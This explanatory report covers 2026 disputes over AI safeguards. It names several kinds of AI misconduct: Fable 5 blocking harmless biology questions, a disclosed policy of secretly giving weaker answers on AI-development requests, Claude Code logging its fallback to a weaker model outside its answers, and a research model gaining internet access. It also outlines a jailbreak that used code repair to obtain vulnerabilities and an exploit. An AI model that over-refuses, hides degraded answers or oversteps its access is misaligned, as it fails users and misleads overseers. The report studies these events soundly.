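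Independent testers also had extra work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded a switch to the weaker model in a separate log instead of in the answer, so anyone measuring Fable 5's abilities had to search the logs to see which model had done each task.

### The Fable 5 biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. The company has explained that its tests showed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that Anthropic did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate such work from ordinary biology. Using a very broad classifier let Anthropic release the model for other subjects while it worked on a narrower one. The company expected the broad classifier to block many harmless requests and knew this would frustrate legitimate users.

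They did. Anthropic itself told The Verge that the safeguards were "overly conservative" and blocked most requests related to biology work, according to Feedbagel, and the model would not answer questions that a high-school student could handle. An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put numbers on the problem. It gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 in each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5's results were:

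| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---:|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on the mix of subjects, but the result for school biology is convincing even with so few questions. If the classifier blocked only 80% of such questions, it would block 15 in a row about 3.5% of the time. The finding that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology is more striking but less certain. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large in that direction about 5% of the time.

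In early August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and clinicians could get more help. The new classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

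An 85% drop could come from a more accurate classifier, a looser rule or both. A more accurate classifier lets more harmless requests through without missing more harmful ones, whereas a looser rule or threshold permits requests that the company previously chose to block. Anthropic's account suggests both. The company says its classifier is now better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram shows the boundary moving into the old safety margin, so Anthropic now accepts some requests it used to block as a precaution.

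The 85% figure does not show how much each contributed, or whether safety suffered. Suppose the old classifier blocked 10,000 harmless requests and caught 99 of 100 harmful ones, and the new one blocks 1,500 harmless requests. Total blocks fall by 84% whether the new classifier catches 99 of the harmful requests or only 90, but at 90, ten times as many get through. Telling these cases apart requires the miss rate before and after the change. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but does not give a rate.

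Anyone with an account could check how often harmless questions trigger a fallback by putting the same 120 questions to Fable 5 again and counting the fallbacks, which the system announces. It is much harder to check whether the classifier blocks the harmful requests it should. A tester would have to send dangerous requests, which could lead to a ban, and would need to know Anthropic's unpublished rules to judge which requests the classifier was supposed to block. An organisation with special access, such as AISI, could do it.

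Anthropic was clearer about a similar change in cybersecurity. It reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because the company now allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not say how much of the reduction came from this rule change.

Anthropic says it had intended from the start to refine the classifier, and the work of rewriting rules and retraining fits that account. The complaints may have made the biology change more urgent, but the only evidence for this is the timing. Commercial pressure does not fully explain the result either, since Anthropic continued to block drug development, where customers would presumably pay a great deal for the strongest model.

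Criticism had a more visible effect on another Fable 5 safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that within hours of the launch, researchers and developers objected to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, which disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Within days, Anthropic had replaced this with a visible fallback. The change made the safeguard more transparent but kept the restriction, so public pressure does not always weaken protection.

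### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers also publish rules for themselves about when a model is too dangerous to train or release. They are supposed to follow these rules even when doing so is expensive. The two best-known revisions to them concern what a company should do if its competitors are less careful.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

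The argument for the clause resembles the argument about uplift. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing the same help protects fewer people and still inconveniences legitimate users. The obvious criticism is that the least careful company then influences everyone else's standards. The conditions limit this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them, and a safeguard can easily be "more protective" than a very weak one. The requirement to announce any adjustment is probably the most useful part, because outsiders can hold OpenAI to it.

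Anthropic's change went further. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once stated that if a model's abilities crossed certain thresholds, the company "will pause training until" adequate safeguards were in place. *Longitudinal review*, a critical history of the company, describes how Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and turned important commitments into public goals. Anthropic now publishes these goals as Frontier Safety Roadmaps and grades its own progress. TIME reported that the new version still promised to delay development, but only if Anthropic considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

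Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the revision to TIME by saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay critical of the decision. He argued that if one company stops while others continue, the world gets the same technology from less careful developers, and he therefore saw the revision as a renewed commitment to safety.

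The Tech Trenches essay argues that a company that promises to slow down only if every other leading company verifiably does so will never have to, because one of them will always refuse. It also notes that the binding commitment was in place when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion and gone by the time they valued it at $380 billion. Its author admits that this timing cannot prove intent. Anthropic's valuation was rising so fast that almost any decision it made in this period would have coincided with a large increase.

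Kaplan's argument is more convincing for training than for safeguards on deployed models. A company that stops training may do little to delay a technology that several others are developing. But if it blocks a dangerous use of its best model, nobody can use a model that capable for that purpose until a competitor catches up. Even a lead of a few months gives defenders time to fix flaws. A safeguard can therefore do some good even if no rival copies it.

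### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, is the clearest source on investor influence. A company files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company raised $81.3 billion from the offering and $26 billion more privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

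As Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains, the filing creates five classes of share. Four of them show how Anthropic separates ownership from control:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
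| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Public shareholders therefore cannot vote out management for spending too much on safeguards. This appears to be deliberate, as two people familiar with the plan told The Information that it would help insulate the founders from shareholder pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Founder control is also common in companies unconnected to safety. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share.

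The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose four of its seven directors. For one of those four seats, if the trust nominates someone or removes the holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting. The trust needs that seat for its majority, which supports the conclusion of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

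Other limits are harder to judge because the trust agreement is not public, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted shortly before the filing. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public mission and the people it affects alongside its shareholders. This status mostly permits directors to put safety before profit, rather than requiring them to, and gives them some protection if investors sue them for doing so. *Longitudinal review* points out that directors chosen by the trust still owe duties to shareholders.

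So if Anthropic narrows a safety margin, investors will not have voted for it, but they can still influence the decision in other ways. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although all of them have pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Anthropic's final prospectus shows $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, against revenue of $33.2 billion in nine months. At that pace, the commitments equal about 20 years of revenue. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, but the company has to keep it growing whoever holds the votes. An investor without votes can also go to the government. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon did this when it warned officials about a Fable 5 jailbreak.

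The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 filing fill about 94 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic warned that people could misuse its models for cyberattacks or in biology, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. It told investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue. It also warned that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

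The State of AI points out that these warnings carry more weight than a blog post because a company can be liable for misleading investors. The same liability encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic recognises a conflict between safety and revenue, but it is not an admission that Anthropic puts revenue first. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks that, to look like a normal company, Anthropic played down how much it would pay for safety.

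### Critics and employees

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the organisers cited the February decision on pauses and accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so their objections probably differed. The statement is evidence of distrust among well-informed people and is based partly on a documented decision, but it contains no new test of Anthropic's safeguards.

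Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He also told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. With so many sources, these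 fears are hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. But they mostly concern whether the companies can control the models, and worried employees are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

On Anthropic's first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared Anthropic to a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour but chooses 90. He also said that business and political pressure would not set the company's pace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). Mowshowitz, however, concludes from the filing that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

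### Grok's images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed a safeguard under much more obvious pressure. It had presented its model Grok as less restricted than its competitors. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, arguing that this would make it easier to hold lawbreakers accountable. The British government objected that the change turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Over the next few days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced another investigation. That same day, X said it would stop all users,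 including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and would block the generation of such images where they were illegal.

The inference that pressure caused X to tighten its restrictions is much stronger than the same inference about Fable 5's biology classifier. X's steps followed one another within days, each stricter than the last, and one restriction applied only in countries where the law required it. A company acting on its own view of the harm would have had no reason to limit a restriction to those countries. However, nobody has published an internal document that shows why X made the changes, and Musk accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship.

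The speed also suggests that X could have added at least some of these restrictions earlier. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the change still obtained sexualised images of people, so a regulator that judges its success by announcements would overestimate what it has achieved.

### Costs that companies accept

Competition does not always weaken safeguards. Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology in its most important product, and Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro even though this lowered the model's score. Both companies made their products worse for some customers without a published order from any government. They may also have expected to benefit, because a serious incident could cost more than the lost sales.

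Business customers can also push for stronger safeguards. A bank that builds a model into its systems does not want an intruder to take control of the model, and can choose another supplier if the safeguards look weak. But customers also count the privacy of their own data as part of security. Anthropic discussed in its filing the commercial problem that its 30-day retention rule had become, and has since relaxed the rule. Demand from the same customers can therefore lead a developer to strengthen a model's screens but weaken its monitoring.

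OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence that a leading developer will stop work even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. In August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the controls it had added, including a ban on live internet access during the most advanced training.

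These short pauses dealt with models escaping control during development and did nothing directly to stop customers from misusing a released one. Still, OpenAI stopped without waiting for its competitors, though Kaplan had argued that a standing commitment to do this no longer made sense. A company can evidently withstand an eleven-day pause, but one with no end date, of the kind Anthropic once promised, would cost far more, and no leading developer has yet tried it.

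## Government orders to change safeguards: the Fable 5 suspension and the Pentagon dispute

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. In 2026, the US government twice tried to make such decisions for Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that the company drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude, and it penalised Anthropic for keeping them. In June, the Department of Commerce penalised the company for restricting its model too little, with an order that took Fable 5 offline after researchers got past its safeguards.

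### The June order

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
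| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Amazon researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 in its first days on sale. It relied on the overlap between repairing code, which the model is supposed to help with, and searching code for flaws, which its safeguards often block. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

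Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Nolan. Jassy mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Anthropic's Mythos models because of the danger cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Two people familiar with Amazon gave this account, and the company may prefer the call to look incidental.

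The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had received no earlier warning. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

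### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

The directive told Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that this was not an order for a general shutdown. Export controls can apply to people inside the country because the government treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export (a "deemed export"), wherever that person is.

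Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. A network address gives some indication of where a person is, but it doesn't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American one. When people use Claude through another company's product, Anthropic may not know who they are. Even a check that caught 99% of foreign nationals would have left Anthropic in breach of the order, because 10,000 out of every million would still have had access. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a check and switched both models off for everyone.

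In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, companies could respond to a future order with a narrower suspension, but they would have to collect identity documents from many more people.

A ban based on nationality was poorly suited to fixing a broken safeguard. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and Anthropic could have obeyed the order without repairing anything if it had been able to verify nationality. The ban makes more sense as a response to foreign governments. A Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, linked Washington's closer oversight of new models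 to fears of misuse by military intelligence users in China and Russia.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued that the technique gave users only routine defensive help that they could get elsewhere. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. If these results are right, the finding demonstrated no uplift and would have been merely informational under the severity scale that Anthropic later drafted.

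However, the results cover only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, and the technique might have worked on difficult flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it has not published a test on harder targets that would support this.

Anthropic's description of the help as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" fits the vulnerability searches better than the exploit. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, so the safeguard failed at something it was designed to do, although the failure probably did little damage. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It did not disclose the exploit until 30 June.

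Officials published much less about their reasons. The best argument for the order starts from Anthropic's warnings that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release. Fable 5 is such a model with safeguards around it, so if the safeguards fail, the public may get what Anthropic said it should not have. Jassy's warning would have sounded alarming for this reason. *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that he told Bessent the researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information for cyberattacks. But the argument assumes that the jailbreak unlocked most of the model's abilities, and the published evidence shows only a narrow jailbreak.

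The published evidence does not establish that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak, although the government's demand to fix it or withdraw the model also implies that the company was leaving it open. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the order came. Anthropic later took about two weeks to train a new classifier, so it could hardly have done so in 90 minutes. But the company said publicly that it considered the finding too minor to justify a recall, and it may not have treated the repair as urgent until the government did.

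It is also unclear whether the government's technical experts checked Amazon's report before the order. The Commerce Department has a body for this purpose, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the order, which left little time to reproduce the result. Neither of Anthropic's June statements mentions a CAISI assessment of the jailbreak before the order. If CAISI made one, publishing it would answer much of the criticism. CAISI later tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, and according to Anthropic its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

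Anthropic also objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. AISI's tests support this objection. AISI had already jailbroken other leading models and Fable 5 itself, and its Fable 5 jailbreak seems at least as serious as Amazon's. A stricter standard for more capable models would be reasonable, but nobody had written one before the government acted.

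### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the model may provide some information in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique, so it does not measure how well the classifier handles variations.

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, so the server administrator's question is more likely to go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has not said how many more requests it flags.

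The fallback also makes the new classifier's safety benefit hard to identify. Anthropic had shown that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. For the tasks in Amazon's report, the classifier may therefore just pass the user to another model that can do them. It protects the public only if the technique would also have worked on harder targets. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said, the repair achieved little, which is hard to reconcile with the government's insistence on it.

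Besides the classifier, Anthropic made several commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, along with the new safeguards it builds in response
- threat intelligence reports before publication, and participation in a vulnerability clearinghouse set up under the executive order of 2 June
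- dedicated staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic says some of these continue work it was already doing, so they are not all concessions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the agreement more broadly in his letter lifting the controls, writing that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, and would report any malicious activity. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents these promises as a condition for lifting the order. Lutnick also posted that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Early access lets officials test a model before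 release, whereas approval would let them block it. The two sides' public descriptions leave it unclear which the government now expects.

The episode also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first released it to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he did not like "the government picking the customers".

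### Amazon's several roles

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. It also hosts Claude for business customers, takes part in Project Glasswing, and develops a competing family of models, Nova. In June it also did safety testing, and its chief executive reported the result to the government.

These roles give Amazon conflicting interests. The suspension cost it sales of Fable 5 on its cloud and threatened the value of its investment, so Jassy had no obvious financial reason to want it. But Nova could give Amazon a commercial motive, and a host also has reason to worry about being blamed if a customer uses its service for an attack. No published evidence shows that Jassy asked for the order. His warning about all the leading models suggests a more general concern, although the government acted against only one company.

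Reporting the flaw to Anthropic was ordinary good practice, but going to the Treasury Secretary was more unusual. The government's attention depended partly on who had found the jailbreak, since an independent researcher with the same finding would have been very unlikely to get such a hearing. Amazon afterwards helped Anthropic and officials review the evidence, and joined the group drafting the severity scale. Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, so its say in how seriously the industry will treat the next jailbreak is another argument for independent grading.

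### The Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions

The earlier dispute concerned a different kind of safeguard, two prohibitions that existed only in a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed many uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, block them or switch off a deployed model.

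In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The company also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

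The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should decide what the military does, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include the "any lawful use" term. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept it. Otherwise, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

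Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the official reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that the military would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also objected that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had said in a meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic meant the exception as a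 concession, but a commander would have good reason to object to making such a call during a battle.

After Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models and so could not switch Claude off, the government argued instead that the company might deliver a corrupted update. Any supplier poses this risk, because hidden behaviour in a model can be hard to detect. But the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other models of its kind, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government's remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular.

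### Two lawsuits with different results

Hegseth had issued the designations under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied a law meant to counter sabotage by adversaries.

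Lin's order relies heavily on timing. Michael wrote his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed it, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, government agencies were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. People who really thought a supplier might sabotage their systems would probably not have behaved like this. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, but the wider punishment was illegal.

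The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second law. In April it refused to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict. At the hearing in May, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Those two judges formed the majority when the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude in its own and its contractors' systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

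The courts disagreed mainly about how much evidence the government needs before it can exclude a supplier it distrusts. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues in the Pentagon's defence that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its product. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier but a weaker reason to label the company a security risk, since a supplier that openly states its conditions behaves quite differently from one that plans to sabotage its product. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might get them excluded.

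The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. Under them, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors supply, but it may not order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

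### Who has the last word

The government showed in June that it can take an American company's model off the market within hours. No court tested the order, because Anthropic obeyed it and negotiated. A lawsuit might have succeeded, but it would have taken time. Even in the Pentagon case, which moved quickly, Anthropic waited almost four weeks for temporary protection and six months for Lin's final ruling, while the whole Fable 5 suspension lasted less than three weeks. A company that loses customers every day its best model is offline can gain more from a quick agreement than from winning in court months later.

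But stopping a model is easier than dictating its safeguards. Anthropic designed the new classifier itself and continued to decide how wide the safety margin should be. In the Pentagon dispute, the government did not get Anthropic to drop its two restrictions. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have tested whether the government can force a developer to supply a model without such restrictions.

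Anthropic's refusal applied only to its own product. Anthropic kept its rule but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. Whether the military uses AI for the two purposes now depends on other suppliers' terms and on the law. The June order was similarly limited, because it removed Fable 5 from the market but left Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 available, all of which could find the flaws in Amazon's report.

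Government officials have also disagreed publicly about Anthropic. In early September, Lutnick said that the company was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic". The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported Michael's reply a day later that the Pentagon still considered it a supply-chain risk. Both officials were talking about trust in the company, which depends on its relations with the administration as well as on how its safeguards perform. Nolan reports that the Pentagon dispute had deepened hostility towards Anthropic among the administration's technology officials before the June order. Without a published technical reason for the order, outsiders cannot rule out that it was a reprisal, though this hostility does not prove that it was.

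On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would presumably have required officials to test Amazon's finding against other models before issuing the order.

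## Legal duties and outside inspection

US federal law contains no such process. The closest equivalent is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 directive, and it allows developers to decline.

### The federal scheme

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework around them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision on a model it is still building, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. This part of the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or permits,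 so a developer that stays out faces no penalty under it.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait considerably longer. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

The tests measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards resist circumvention. Two models with the same hacking ability would get the same designation even if one had Fable 5's classifiers and the other had none. The tests don't cover biology.

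Officials finished the framework by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but did not publish it. The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August, officials went through it with more than ten companies in a closed meeting. They said that open-weight models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove, would be exempt for now, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

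Several groups have tried to get the framework published. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria before the August meeting, and a coalition of left and right later asked for the full text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules over open-source developers, most of whom have not. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found very little in them. The administration has since declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information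 on AI Testing Framework*.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train their models on published ones. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, because a developer could know who decides, how long the decision takes and how to contest it without learning anything about the questions.

Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai that the scheme amounts to "soft compliance", because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. The suspension of Fable 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 support this view. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects a slower kind of pressure. If most developers take part, participation may become the standard of care for judging a company that stayed out. Because the threshold is classified, a developer may not know in advance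 whether its model meets it.

### The September accord

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a second voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The White House announced no way to enforce the promises, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

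The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
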